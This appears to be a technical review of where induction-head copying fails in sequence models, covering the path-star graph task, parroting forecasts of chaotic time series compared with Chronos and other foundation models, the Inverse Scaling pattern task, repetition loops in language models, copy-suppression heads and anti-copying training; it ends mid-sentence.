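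The strongest challenge to the original explanation came from Arvid Frydenlund of the University of Toronto. Frydenlund's *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) reported that models could learn versions of the task with teacher forcing, and proved that a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the arm's length is enough. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), Frydenlund then looked for the smallest changes that would let an ordinary next-token predictor succeed.

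More data alone did not help. Frydenlund trained eight-layer models on 100 million fresh examples, 500 times as many as in the original experiment, and they still failed on graphs with only nine nodes. Several small changes to the data or the training did make the task learnable:

- hiding or replacing some of the answer tokens in the input
- setting the goal at any node along the arm during training, not just the end
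- mixing graphs of different sizes
- training on trees with side branches, then testing on the original graphs
- keeping the connections of each arm in order, though still mixed with those of other arms

The last change helps because information in these models flows only forward. If the connections can come in any order, the model must learn different ways of combining them depending on which comes first.

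Moving the goal is the most informative change because it leaves the shortcut intact. The model still sees the correct answer so far and can predict each later node with one lookup. But when the goal is close to the centre, the first choice needs only one or two backward lookups, so the model can learn short chains before long ones. Frydenlund concludes that the original task lacks easier versions of itself, and that removing the shortcut isn't essential.

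This probably also explains why the k-hop models succeeded. Their training data included every number of hops from 0 to 16, and each position had its own answer, so the models had plenty of short chains to learn from. If the data had contained only 16-hop problems with a single answer each, training might have failed too, but Sanford and colleagues didn't test this.

Another of Frydenlund's experiments casts doubt on the idea that the models fail at planning. Before answering, the models had to list the first and last node of every arm. They learned to identify these nodes and put them in order, but usually couldn't match the first node of an arm to its last, and only 4 of 80 training runs solved the task. Matching the two ends involves no choice between arms, so the difficulty seems to lie in following the chain.

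None of Frydenlund's methods worked reliably as the number or length of the arms grew, even though the largest graphs had only five arms or 15 nodes per arm. Results also depended heavily on details of the setup. Moving the goal worked in only 3 of 20 runs with the original paper's fixed dataset, larger set of labels and prompt order. Saparov and colleagues (2025), cited by Frydenlund, found that transformers can learn to search more varied graphs but have increasing trouble as the graphs grow.

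Other researchers have changed what the model predicts. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) adds a second training target, ranking tokens by how soon they will appear. An eight-layer transformer trained this way was perfect on graphs with five arms of length five. Ordinary next-token training and two methods that predict several future tokens at once failed on the same graphs. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains a model to predict its own next internal state and reports close to 100 percent accuracy on every graph tested.

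These results show that the architecture can solve the task, but they don't establish that next-token prediction causes the failure. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) still attributes the failure to the next-token objective, on the grounds that more data doesn't help. That claim is too broad, because the same objective succeeds with slightly different data in Frydenlund's experiments. Bachmann and Nagarajan also conjectured that the problem would extend to tasks such as writing a story that opens with a conflict and explains its backstory later, which requires deciding on the backstory first. They didn't test this, and natural text contains many easier problems of the kind that Frydenlund's models needed.

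*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) compares ordinary training with training to predict two tokens at once, in two-layer transformers with one head per layer. The graphs had two arms and three nodes per path, so the correct first step was the node just before the goal. Attention patterns in the model trained on two-token prediction showed that it worked backward from the goal to that node. An eight-layer model with eight heads per layer had similar attention patterns on graphs with five arms and five nodes per path.

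## Chaotic time series

A chaotic system never returns to exactly the same state, so measurements of it contain no exact repeat for an induction head to continue. But they repeatedly come close to earlier values, so a forecaster can find the closest match and copy what followed it. In *Context Parroting*, Zhang and Gilpin (2025) found that this rule predicts chaotic systems better than several large neural networks built for forecasting. Their comparison of the rule to an induction head is only an analogy, since they didn't disable any heads to test the link.

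### Chaos and the models that forecast it

A dynamical system is a rule that determines each state of something from the state before. The system is chaotic if its states stay within bounds while small differences between them grow exponentially on average. Two copies that start almost alike drift apart as

gap after time t ≈ initial gap · e^(λt),

until the gap is about as wide as the system's whole range. The growth rate λ is the largest Lyapunov exponent, and 1/λ is the Lyapunov time, in which a small error grows by a factor of about 2.7. Measuring the starting state ten times as precisely therefore extends a forecast by only ln 10, or 2.3, Lyapunov times. The states that the system settles into form its attractor. In chaotic systems this is usually a fractal, so its dimension need not be a whole number.

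Time-series foundation models are networks trained on large, varied collections of series, often containing hundreds of billions of values. They can forecast an unfamiliar series from its recent past without retraining. Chronos, from Amazon, works most like a language model. It scales each value, sorts it into one of 4,096 bins, and predicts the next bin as if it were the next word. Most other models take the numbers directly as input, often in patches of several consecutive values, and are trained to output numbers.

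An earlier paper, *Zero-shot forecasting of chaotic systems* (Zhang and Gilpin, 2024), found that foundation models could compete with networks trained on the system being forecast, particularly when training data were scarce. It also identified copying from the context as one way the foundation models did this.

### Copying the closest match

Zhang and Gilpin turned this behaviour into an algorithm with four steps:

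1. Take the last D values of the series.
2. Measure the distance between this stretch and every earlier stretch of D values, leaving out the most recent ones.
3. Choose the closest stretch.
4. Copy the values that followed it, up to the end of the series, and repeat them if the forecast has to be longer.

The rule needs no training and takes about a millionth of the computation Chronos does. It matches several values because one measurement rarely determines the state of a system. For example, it takes two successive positions to tell which way a pendulum is swinging. Floris Takens proved that, under mild conditions, 2d + 1 successive values of a single variable are enough to reconstruct an attractor of dimension d. The longer match has the same purpose as matching on several symbols in a Markov chain.

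For the map x → 4x(1 − x), one value is the whole state, so D can be 1. Starting from 0.3, the series runs

0.3, 0.840, 0.538, 0.994, 0.022, 0.088, 0.321.

The closest earlier value to 0.321 is the 0.3 at the start, so the rule copies what followed it.

| Step | Copied value | True value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.840 | 0.872 | 0.032 |
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.448 | 0.090 |
| 3 | 0.994 | 0.989 | 0.005 |
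| 4 | 0.022 | 0.043 | 0.021 |
| 5 | 0.088 | 0.166 | 0.078 |
| 6 | 0.321 | 0.554 | 0.233 |

If the copied and true values are x and y, each step multiplies the gap by 4 · |1 − x − y|. The gap almost closes at the third step because 0.538 and 0.448 sum to nearly 1. It then grows by a factor of three to four at every step and passes 0.2 at the sixth step. Over a long run of this map, a small gap doubles at each step on average.

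The seven values are enough for a perfect forecast, because they give six examples of a value and its successor, and three examples determine a parabola. Even a straight line through the two examples nearest to 0.321 would predict 0.854 for the first step, which is closer to the truth than the 0.840 that parroting copies without working out any rule behind the data. A classical method by Farmer and Sidorowich (1987) similarly fits a linear rule to several close matches.

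### The benchmark

Zhang and Gilpin tested parroting on a standard collection of 135 chaotic systems with three to six variables each, from fields such as neuroscience, climate science and astrophysics. They sampled every system 30 times per Lyapunov time, so that fast and slow systems would be about equally hard. Each forecaster received 512 values of one variable, about 17 Lyapunov times, and predicted the next 300. The researchers repeated this for every variable and for 20 random starting points per system.

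They measured the error of a forecast by

sMAPE = (200/T) · Σ |true − forecast| / (|true| + |forecast|), with the sum over T time points.

No forecast stays accurate for ten Lyapunov times, so they also tested whether the forecasts at least resembled the real system. They compared how often the true and predicted series visited each region of the attractor, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical.

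Parroting did better on both measures than Chronos, Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM, Time-MoE, Moirai and DynaMix. The first five are transformers with 11 to 500 million parameters, and DynaMix is a small recurrent network trained on chaotic systems. Parroting's forecasts stayed acceptably close to the truth for an average of 2.15 Lyapunov times, compared with 1.68 for Chronos, 1.07 for TimesFM, 0.92 for Time-MoE and 0.79 for Chronos-Bolt.

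The sMAPE formula exaggerates the error of a model that predicts the average. Each series had an average of zero, and a forecast of exactly zero scores 200, the worst possible value, however small the true values are. But the ranking doesn't depend on this, because parroting also had the lowest mean absolute error and mean squared error. One Lyapunov time ahead, its mean absolute error was 0.23, against 0.30 for Chronos and 0.38 to 0.49 for Time-MoE, TimesFM and Chronos-Bolt.

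Noise reduced parroting's lead. With random errors of about 10 percent added to every value, its forecasts lasted 1.04 Lyapunov times, compared with 0.89 for Chronos and TimesFM. Matches are worse in a noisy series, and parroting copies the noise along with the values.

Chronos was better than parroting when the context was short. A short stretch of a chaotic series may contain no close match, and Zhang and Gilpin observe that Chronos is good at continuing a local trend, which may work better then. Chronos might also adjust the length of the match to the series, whereas parroting uses a fixed length D. Chronos must therefore have methods besides copying, though the researchers didn't identify them. Parroting was better with longer contexts. It kept improving as the context grew, while Chronos can use only 512 values.

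### Copying and sliding to the mean

Among the foundation models, Chronos often copied when it should have learned the system's law. TimesFM, Time-MoE and Chronos-Bolt underestimated the swings of the series, and their forecasts often soon drifted towards its average. Zhang and Gilpin argue that a model which can't beat parroting has arguably failed to learn the physics of the system. Recovering the law is much harder in their benchmark than in the map above, because the models see only one of several variables. Doing worse than copying is less understandable, since the context contains everything needed for the copy.

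The researchers link the two failures to the training loss. Suppose each value in a series is either 0 or 1, with equal probability. A forecast of 0.5 has an expected squared error of 0.25, while a forecast of 0 or 1 has one of 0.5. Training on squared error therefore favours a value that the series never takes. Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, tested several models on such a series. TimesFM, trained on squared error, moved towards the mean. Chronos-Bolt, trained on a loss that favours the median, also gave intermediate values. Chronos picks a bin and is trained with the same loss as a language model, so it can give both outcomes a high probability and then forecast one of them.

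A chaotic system is deterministic, but several futures remain possible when a model can't infer its exact state. Beyond the predictable range, a flat line at the mean has an expected squared error equal to the variance of the series, half that of copying an unrelated stretch. This doesn't fully justify the forecasts that slid to the mean, because they did so too early. From the same 512 values, parroting gave usable forecasts for about twice as long as TimesFM.

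The loss is probably not the only cause. Chronos and Chronos-Bolt have the same kind of transformer and similar training data, but they also represent numbers differently. Yu and colleagues found that Chronos's bins make neighbouring values more distinct, which concentrates its attention on the most relevant part of the context. Chronos-Bolt spreads its attention more widely, and its patches of 16 values hide fast fluctuations. They also trained a version with patches of one value to remove the effect of patch size, but the number representation and the loss still changed together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

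Attention itself can also smooth a forecast. A steady oscillation follows the rule

next value = 2 cos(ω) · current value − previous value,

where ω is the angle it advances per step. The previous value has a negative weight, while attention shares are never negative. Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues (2025), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems*, showed that a single attention head with no MLP therefore can't represent rules that mix positive and negative weights, and produces forecasts that are too smooth. Several heads could combine weights of opposite signs, so this limit doesn't apply directly to the large models.

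### Turbulence, hearts, circuits and oscillators

The 135 systems are simulations with few variables. To check whether the result holds for larger systems, Zhang and Gilpin added a simulated turbulent flow behind an obstacle, electrocardiograms, measurements from 28 coupled electronic circuits, and a simulation of 23 coupled oscillators. The table gives the mean absolute error over 50 steps and the divergence between the true and predicted attractors; lower is better for both.

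| Data | Parroting, error | Best foundation model, error | Parroting, divergence | Best foundation model, divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbulent flow | 0.403 | 0.382 (Moirai) | 0.028 | 0.005 (DynaMix) |
| Electrocardiograms | 0.624 | 0.684 (Moirai) | 0.065 | 0.099 (DynaMix) |
| Electronic circuits | 0.083 | 0.111 (Chronos) | 0.572 | 0.383 (TimesFM) |
| Oscillators | 0.004 | 0.004 (Moirai) | 0.001 | 0.010 (Moirai) |

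Parroting lost on turbulence by both measures, and Time-MoE also had a lower error. The difference in error is small compared with the variation between forecasts, which had a standard deviation of about 0.2. On the electrocardiograms, parroting had the lowest absolute error but came third on squared error, behind Moirai and Time-MoE. Squared error gives more weight to large misses, and a copied heartbeat that comes slightly too early or too late misses the whole spike. The oscillators hardly test forecasting skill, because an error of 0.004 from pure copying means the series almost repeated itself.

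Parroting was still the only method to rank in the top three on every dataset and measure. Each foundation model did badly on at least one. DynaMix, for example, was best at reproducing the turbulent attractor but had by far the worst divergence on the circuits, at 2.94.

### How error falls with context length

A longer context helps parroting because it contains closer matches. Suppose that L past states are scattered over an attractor of dimension d. The number of them within a small distance r of the current state is proportional to L · r^d, which is roughly what the dimension of a fractal means. The closest match lies at the distance where this number is about one, so

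L · r^d ≈ constant, and therefore r ≈ constant · L^(−1/d).

The average one-step-ahead error is proportional to r, so it shrinks with the same power of L as r does. Halving the error requires four times as much context on a two-dimensional attractor and 32 times as much on a five-dimensional one.

Zhang and Gilpin estimated the exponent for each chaotic system and found a rank correlation of about 0.85 with 1/d. This supports the idea that dimension controls how fast parroting improves, but a rank correlation compares only the order of the systems, so it doesn't show that each exponent equals 1/d.

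More context should help much less with forecasts further ahead. By the formula for the growing gap, the time until a forecast fails depends on the logarithm of r, so five times as much context should add only (ln 5)/d Lyapunov times, or 0.8 if d is 2. The gain appears larger in one of the paper's checks, where sampling the systems 10 times per Lyapunov time instead of 50 let the same 512 values cover five times as much time, and the usable forecast grew from 1.41 to 4.70 Lyapunov times. The estimate must leave something out, perhaps that some of the systems nearly repeat themselves once the context covers a full cycle, which would raise the average.

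The scaling law may also explain a puzzling result about language models. In 2024, Toni Liu and colleagues reported that models trained on text could forecast dynamical systems, with a one-step error that fell as a power of the context length. Parroting produces the same kind of curve, and a model that had learned to copy from text could apply that skill to numbers. But other methods also produce power laws, so a power law alone doesn't show that a model is parroting.

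### Can a copied loop be chaotic?

A parroted forecast eventually repeats the same stretch forever, which a chaotic system never does. Durstewitz, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) consider this a basic error in *Position*, which argues for building forecasting models on dynamical systems theory. A periodic series has a largest Lyapunov exponent of zero, so the forecast isn't chaotic, however well it fits in other ways.

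Zhang and Gilpin accept that the forecast is periodic but point out that a long copied loop looks chaotic over any stretch shorter than the loop. They tested this by forecasting 9,488 values from 512, which forces parroting to repeat its loop at least 18 times. They then estimated properties of each predicted attractor and correlated them with the true ones across the systems. For the fractal dimension, the correlation was 0.72 for parroting, 0.52 for DynaMix and 0.12 for Chronos. For the largest Lyapunov exponent, it was 0.47 for DynaMix, 0.34 for parroting and 0.27 for Chronos.

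Parroting reproduced the shape of the attractor more accurately, while DynaMix was better at reproducing the rate at which errors grow, the property that defines chaos. Measures of shape favour copying because a copied loop consists of real data and so visits the right regions about as often as it should. Zhang and Gilpin themselves warn that parroting can score misleadingly well on both short-term and long-term measures of accuracy.

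In tests by Durstewitz and colleagues, DynaMix was the only foundation model that reproduced chaotic attractors over long forecasts. Chronos, Chronos-2, TiRex and Panda all settled into a constant value or a cycle. Two of the researchers created DynaMix. It has about 0.01 percent as many parameters as Chronos and was trained on only 34 systems, so the larger models don't fail for lack of size. Training on dynamical systems isn't enough to reproduce the attractors, because Panda was also trained entirely on simulated systems, though for short-term accuracy.

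Durstewitz and colleagues recommend a return to recurrent networks because, they argue, transformers have no natural way to represent the flow of time. They also write that the training procedure may matter far more than the architecture. DynaMix differs from its rivals in both architecture and training, so its success isn't evidence for one explanation over the other.

### The link to induction heads

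Zhang and Gilpin suggest that several induction heads together could produce parroting, and they make the connection more precise with a formula. A general forecaster can average what followed every earlier stretch j, with weights that depend on its distance from the latest stretch:

weight(j) ∝ exp(−distance(j)² / 2σ²).

When σ is very small, only the closest match counts and the formula reduces to parroting. As σ grows, the weights even out until the forecast is close to the average of the series. In the example above, this would move the prediction for the first step from 0.840 to 0.467. Replacing the distance with a product of the two stretches turns the weights into a simplified form of attention. The same operation can therefore produce both failures of the foundation models, depending on how much weight it gives the closest matches.

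The textbook induction head still cannot match values that are close but not identical, as parroting requires. If 4,096 bins covered the range from 0 to 1 evenly, 0.300 and 0.321 would be about 85 bins apart and would count as different tokens. Chronos starts training with unrelated vectors for its bins, so it has to learn which bins are neighbours before a query for one value can match a key for a nearby value.

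The head needs an approximate match only to start copying. After it has copied D values, the end of the sequence is identical to a stretch of the context, so an exact search at each step will find the same place again and the head can continue from there.

Yu and colleagues gave Chronos a context made of one repeated piece of a chaotic series, and the model's attention focused almost entirely on the part most relevant to the next value. We would expect this from an induction head, so it is some evidence that Chronos has one, but it isn't causal evidence.

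The most direct intervention on Chronos targeted features, which are directions in the residual stream, rather than heads. In *Dissecting Chronos*, Mishra (2026) used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal vectors into many separate features, and removed 392 features one at a time. Every removal made the forecasts worse. The most important features were in the middle of the encoder, the part of Chronos that reads the context. Many of the features Mishra could label there responded to sudden changes in level. Features for repeating seasonal patterns were common only in the encoder's last layer, where removing many features at once did no harm.

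These results are at most weak evidence against copying as the main mechanism. The data were temperature and load records from electricity transformers, which aren't a test of chaos. The method also has a flaw. For 200 of the features, removing the feature increased the error by almost the same amount (mean 2.37, standard deviation 0.03). This uniform increase probably comes from replacing the model's vectors with the autoencoder's imperfect copies, which happened in every test, rather than from the missing feature.

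Small transformers trained from scratch can do more than copy from their context. In *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context*, Bao, Lai and Gilpin (2026) trained two-layer models with one attention head per layer on a single chaotic system, with values sorted into 100 bins, and tested them on a different system. Across 100 pairs of systems, the models forecast the unfamiliar one better than simple baselines such as predicting the mean.

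The models behaved more like a statistical induction head, which counts what followed every earlier match, than like parroting, which copies what followed a single match. Bao and colleagues tabulated what each model predicted after every short sequence of bins and found that the resulting transition probabilities reproduced the slowest patterns of the true system. The number of past values that the predictions effectively depended on grew in proportion to the system's dimension. The models received only one variable, so they must have inferred from the context how much history they needed.

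With counting, the error in the estimated probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, should also follow a power law, shrinking in proportion to 1/L, and the trained models followed this closely. With parroting, the exponent depends on the dimension of the attractor, so comparing exponents across systems of different dimension could help distinguish the two methods in a large model, provided that the error is measured the same way for both.

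Bao and colleagues inferred the counting method from the models' outputs and from attention averaged over both layers. A two-layer transformer can count this way, so an induction circuit is the likely explanation, but they didn't confirm it by removing a head.

### Newer models and driven systems

Chronos-2 is a much stronger forecaster than its predecessors on ordinary data. *Chronos-2* (2026) reports that the model won 86 to 88 percent of its comparisons with other models on GIFT-Eval, a broad forecasting benchmark, while Chronos-Bolt won 64 to 69 percent. Chronos-2 still fails to reproduce chaotic attractors, so high scores on such benchmarks are little evidence that a model can handle chaotic systems.

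The model doesn't always copy, however. *Attenuated in-context identification in time-series foundation models* (Won, 2026) tested it on simulated machines driven by an outside force, such as a vibrating mass on a spring. The model received the past force and motion, plus the future force. Copying works poorly in this test because the future force is new. The model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.78 with the true motion and only 0.16 with a continuation copied from the closest match.

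Still, Chronos-2 had only partly learned the law. When Won changed the future force, the model's predictions changed in the right direction but by only 33 to 80 percent of the true amount. On the simplest oscillator, its error was 0.57 even with 8,192 past values, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. A standard linear method reached 0.02 with 256 values. Fine-tuning the model for 26 minutes on simulated driven systems reduced its error on that oscillator from 0.67 to 0.17 with 1,024 values, so much of the weakness came from its training data. These systems weren't chaotic, and nobody has repeated the test on chaotic ones.

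### Drifting series and new regimes

Parroting relies on the future resembling the past. In a series that rises steadily, the closest match to the latest values is usually a recent, slightly lower stretch, so the forecast repeats values the series has already passed and can never exceed the highest value in the context. Copying the changes between values instead of the values would handle a constant drift. Zhang and Gilpin leave a version for drifting series to future work, and note that newer foundation models already handle simple cases.

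A change of regime is harder to predict, because a slowly changing condition can push a system past a tipping point and into behaviour that appears nowhere in the record. Durstewitz and colleagues describe a simulated nerve cell that switches from bursts of activity to regular spiking. The record before the switch contains no regular spiking to copy, so neither parroting nor an induction head could predict it. A recurrent network trained only on data from before the switch did predict it, because it had learned an approximate rule for how the cell's behaviour changes over time. Whether this works depends on the system, and the problem has no solution in its most general form, because the same record can be consistent with many different futures.

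## Sequences whose repeated pattern should not be continued

Copying fails on a time series that changes regime because nothing in its past resembles what comes next. It can also fail when an induction head finds an exact earlier match, because the token that followed last time is now the wrong prediction. This can happen when the prompt contains an instruction to break the pattern, or when a phrase has already appeared often enough.

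### An instruction to break the pattern

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, describe the 11 winners out of 99 submissions. One of them, Pattern Match Suppression by Tomasz Korbak, has 1,428 items. In a typical item, the prompt asks for six symbols that alternate between A and B "but ending unexpectedly", and then gives the first five:

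A, B, A, B, A,

The model has to choose between A and B, and the correct answer is A. People agreed with the intended answer on every item in a sample.

Each item has two options, so a random guess would be right half the time. The smallest model in every series except GPT-3 got some items right, while nearly all the larger ones scored zero, which means they detected the pattern and continued it every time. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that small models do better because they are worse at detecting the pattern. The only larger models to score above zero were two versions of GPT-4 and a GPT-3 series fine-tuned on answers that people had rated highly. One of the GPT-4 versions had no such fine-tuning, so it may not be necessary for scoring above zero.

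McKenzie and colleagues cite induction heads as a motivation for the task, but they recorded only the models' answers and didn't examine any heads. A textbook induction head wouldn't make this mistake by itself. If the comma is a separate token, as it is for GPT-3, the head attends to the symbols after earlier commas, which are B, A, B and A, so it doesn't favor either one. A head that also matches the token before the comma attends only to the two Bs. The error therefore requires this longer match or some other way of tracking the alternation.

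These scores are now dated, and the trend was already less clear at the time. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested larger models from Google's PaLM series on the 11 winning tasks. Accuracy on six of them fell with model size, then rose again in the largest models. With one solved example in the prompt, none of the 11 tasks still showed a steady decline. McKenzie and colleagues admit that the original wording left the meaning of "unexpectedly" vague, and an example of a broken pattern makes it clearer.

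### How a loop sustains itself

Language models sometimes repeat a word or passage until they reach their output limit. Such a loop can start when a phrase recurs in the text. An induction head then raises the probability of whatever followed the phrase earlier, and if the model copies for long enough, it reaches the phrase again.

Every pass through the loop adds another match. Suppose that each match outscores every other token by 8, as in the earlier attention examples, and that there are 10,000 other tokens. With m earlier copies, the matches together get

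share of attention = m · e^8 / (m · e^8 + 10,000).

This is 23 percent for one copy, 37 percent for two, 60 percent for five and 75 percent for ten. The same token follows every match, so the matches reinforce one another, unlike those in the experiments where a repeated word had a new successor each time. The matching stretch also gets longer, which helps heads that compare more than one token.

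The rising confidence can be reasonable, since a line that has already appeared five times in a document, such as a chorus, is likely to appear again. But when a model generates the text, the five copies are its own output, and it still treats them as evidence about the document.

Whether a loop continues also depends on how the program picks tokens from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. If each token in a ten-token loop has a probability of 0.9, sampling from these probabilities completes the next pass 35 percent of the time (0.9 to the tenth power), while greedy decoding always completes it.

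Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, measured this feedback in Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They gave the models the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 sentences and let them continue with greedy decoding. The text fell into repetition in 82 percent of cases, and the average probability of the tokens in a loop rose with each repetition. These are small base models, and greedy decoding is the method most prone to loops, so we can't infer from this figure how often a current chatbot gets stuck in one.

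### The case against induction heads

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) most directly blame induction heads for excessive repetition, in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*. They asked five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters to repeat a given token between 2 and 512 times. The models usually repeated it too often, and beyond some number they no longer stopped. With rare tokens, they tended to stop too early.

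To find the heads responsible, the researchers used activation patching, which copies a component's output from one run of the model into another. They ran the model on a sequence with a pair of tokens to copy, and again with the second token of the pair replaced by a random one. They then inserted each head's output from the first run into the second and measured how much of the correct token's logit returned:

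influence = (patched logit − corrupted logit) / (original logit − corrupted logit).

They counted the top 2 percent of heads as induction heads. Their "toxicity ratio" is these heads' share of the total absolute influence of all heads, and they call a model toxic when the ratio reaches 0.65. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the ratio rose sharply over 512 repetitions and stayed fairly low on ordinary exam questions. The model's uncertainty about the next token also fell faster when the ratio was high.

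This is a correlation, and part of it follows from the method. The researchers chose the heads for their large influence on copying, so we would expect them to have a large share of the influence whenever the model copies. A loop of one word is also a poor test of induction. In "apple apple apple", the token after an earlier "apple" is another "apple", so a head that attends to the earlier "apple" itself makes the same prediction as an induction head. The paper adds a proof that uncertainty must collapse, but in its formula uncertainty falls by at least a fixed amount at every toxic step, which would soon take it below zero.

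The intervention is better evidence because it changes the heads. Wang and colleagues divided the output of the selected heads by log(t + 2), where t is the number of tokens generated so far. With natural logarithms, this leaves about a fifth of the output after 120 tokens and a sixth after 500. The repetition then stopped, and perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) on ordinary text rose only from 2.21 to 2.25.

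But the model, which had repeated far too many times before the intervention, now stopped far too early. The paper states that the model accurately followed requests for up to 512 repetitions, yet its table gives an output of 118.9 tokens for a request of 512. Dividing the heads' output by t, which nearly removes it after 100 tokens, let the model continue for longer, to 186.7 tokens. If these heads drive the loop, the stronger treatment should have ended it sooner. Halving their output throughout didn't end it at all. The paper also has no comparison in which the researchers scaled down an equal number of other heads.

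Wang and colleagues argue that the models' problem isn't counting, since they overshoot much more often than they undershoot. But a model that has lost count would also overshoot if its context contained only a repeated word. The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that the selected heads help sustain the repetition and that weakening them doesn't enable the model to stop on time.

### Other heads, neurons and features

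Mahaut and Franzon dispute that loops have a single cause. They compared loops that arose after natural text with loops they started deliberately, by giving the model only two copies of the repeated passage. The generated words were identical in the two conditions, but the model was much less confident at the beginning of the deliberate loops. Some of this difference comes from the experiment's design, because the passages came from the model's own most likely continuations of the natural text and so were bound to have a high probability there.

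The heads involved also differed between the two conditions. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, two heads promoted the loop in both, but after natural text they became most active only once the passage had appeared twice. Another head promoted only the natural loops, and another only the deliberate ones. In the natural condition, many heads each contributed a little.

To get these results, Mahaut and Franzon trained a map from each head's output to the model's final prediction and read off which token it favoured. The map shows what one can predict from a head's output, but they didn't ablate any heads to test what would happen without them, so their evidence for two mechanisms is correlational. It still shows that a loop made by repeating a prompt may be a poor substitute for one that arises by itself, which is also a problem for the toxicity study.

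Other researchers look outside the attention heads. *Repetition Neurons* identifies individual MLP neurons that become active as text repeats. In Gemma-2B, these neurons were most common in some of the same layers as the induction heads, but the two did not align strongly in Pythia-2.8B or LLaMA-3.2-3B. Sharing a layer is weak evidence of a connection, and a neuron can also use the output of a head several layers earlier. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in a layer-by-layer causal analysis by Doan and colleagues, the neurons often sit downstream of induction heads and amplify the copying signal. In *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead look for the cause in the model's internal features, which need not belong to any one head or neuron.

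### Heads that work against copying

Transformers also contain heads that lower the probability of a copied token. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies one of these, the eighth head in the eleventh layer of GPT-2 small. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because it has just appeared. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

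This head looks for the token that the model is about to predict, whereas an induction head with its sign reversed would look for the current token. It can therefore counteract any component that copies, whether or not the copied token came from a matching passage.

McDougall and colleagues tested the explanation by ablating everything the head does except suppress tokens that the model was already predicting. They compared the model's output on ordinary web text with its output when they removed the head's direct effect entirely. Suppression accounted for 76.9 percent of that effect. The head's direct effect also makes the model less overconfident, whereas most other heads make it more so.

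The evidence for a connection to repeated sequences is weaker. Olsson and colleagues had noticed heads that match a repeated passage and lower the probability of the token that followed it earlier. McDougall and colleagues call these anti-induction heads, but Veitsman and colleagues use that name for heads that retrieve the token before a match. Across several models, heads that suppressed a copied name in one task also tended to suppress the correct token in repeated random sequences, and the GPT-2 head ranked first on both measures. This correlation suggests that one mechanism produces both effects, but the ablation on web text doesn't test this.

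Suppression also complicates the ablation of induction heads. When a copying head is removed, the suppressing heads have less to suppress, which partly makes up for the loss. McDougall and colleagues measured this effect on sentences in which GPT-2 has to copy the correct one of two names. After they removed the three main copying heads, weaker suppression from two heads accounted for 39 percent of the compensation in later layers. An ablation can therefore understate how much a copying head normally contributes.

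Heads that suppress repetition evidently don't prevent loops. In the loops that Mahaut and Franzon deliberately induced, a few heads favoured leaving the loop, and they became more numerous and stronger with each pass, but the text kept repeating. Under greedy decoding, such heads affect the output only if they change which token is most probable.

### Training a model against repetition

McDougall and colleagues don't know why suppressing heads form. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, provide some evidence that the training data matter. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on ordinary text, but left out of the loss every token that completed a pair of tokens already seen in the context. This method, which they call HAPAX, excluded 31.7 percent of the tokens from the loss.

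The researchers describe this as removing the pressure to copy, but it also penalizes copying. Suppose a sequence contains A B and later A again. If B comes next, the pair A B has occurred before, so the prediction doesn't count toward the loss. If a different token comes next and the pair is new, the prediction does count, and B was the wrong answer. Whenever the loss counts, then, every token that followed A earlier is wrong, so the best strategy is to find those tokens and rule them out, which is the opposite of induction.

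After 5,000 training steps, the HAPAX model continued repeated random sequences correctly 13.3 percent of the time, compared with 93.7 percent for an ordinary model. A third model, trained with the same number of tokens excluded at random, reached 93.5 percent, so the choice of excluded tokens, not their number, reduced copying. On repeated passages of real text, the HAPAX model's accuracy first rose to about the level it reached without any repetition and then declined, which a mere failure to learn copying would not explain.

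Şahin and colleagues then examined the ten heads in each model with the highest induction scores. They ablated each head by replacing its output at the last position with its average over ordinary text, which left the previous-token heads' record intact. Six of the ten heads in the HAPAX model had been lowering the probability of the correct token, compared with two of ten in the ordinary model. The ablation establishes what the heads do on repeated random sequences. How the training method affects the number of heads that lower this probability is less certain, because each model had only one main training run.

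The six heads still attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence, which they must do to suppress it. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that the induction score alone is a robust test for induction heads, because the ability to copy is spread over nearly all heads. By that test, some of the heads that suppress copying most strongly could count as induction heads.

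## Few-shot tasks with abstract rules

Copying also fails when the right answer appears nowhere in the prompt. Suppose a prompt gives two pairs of opposites and the start of a third:

hot: cold, tall: short, early:

The next word should be "late". At the last colon, a textbook induction head attends to the words after the earlier colons, so it favours "cold" and "short". Matching on the last two tokens doesn't help, because "early" hasn't occurred before. Language models can still often complete such a prompt correctly.

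In a few-shot task, a model has to infer a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case. Its induction heads can explain a failure only if the model relies on them for that kind of task. Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about how much models rely on them for few-shot tasks.

### The case for induction heads

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. The rule they had in mind is looser than literal copying. The head finds something similar to the current token and predicts something similar to what followed it. One of their examples is the head that matched words across three languages. Another head was tested on lines made of two words, a colon and a number. The number depended on the kinds of words, so "January bird" had the same number as "April fish" but not as "grey bird". At the colons, the head gave about 65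 percent of its attention to the correct positions. With four categories, attention spread evenly over the earlier numbers would have given about 25 percent.

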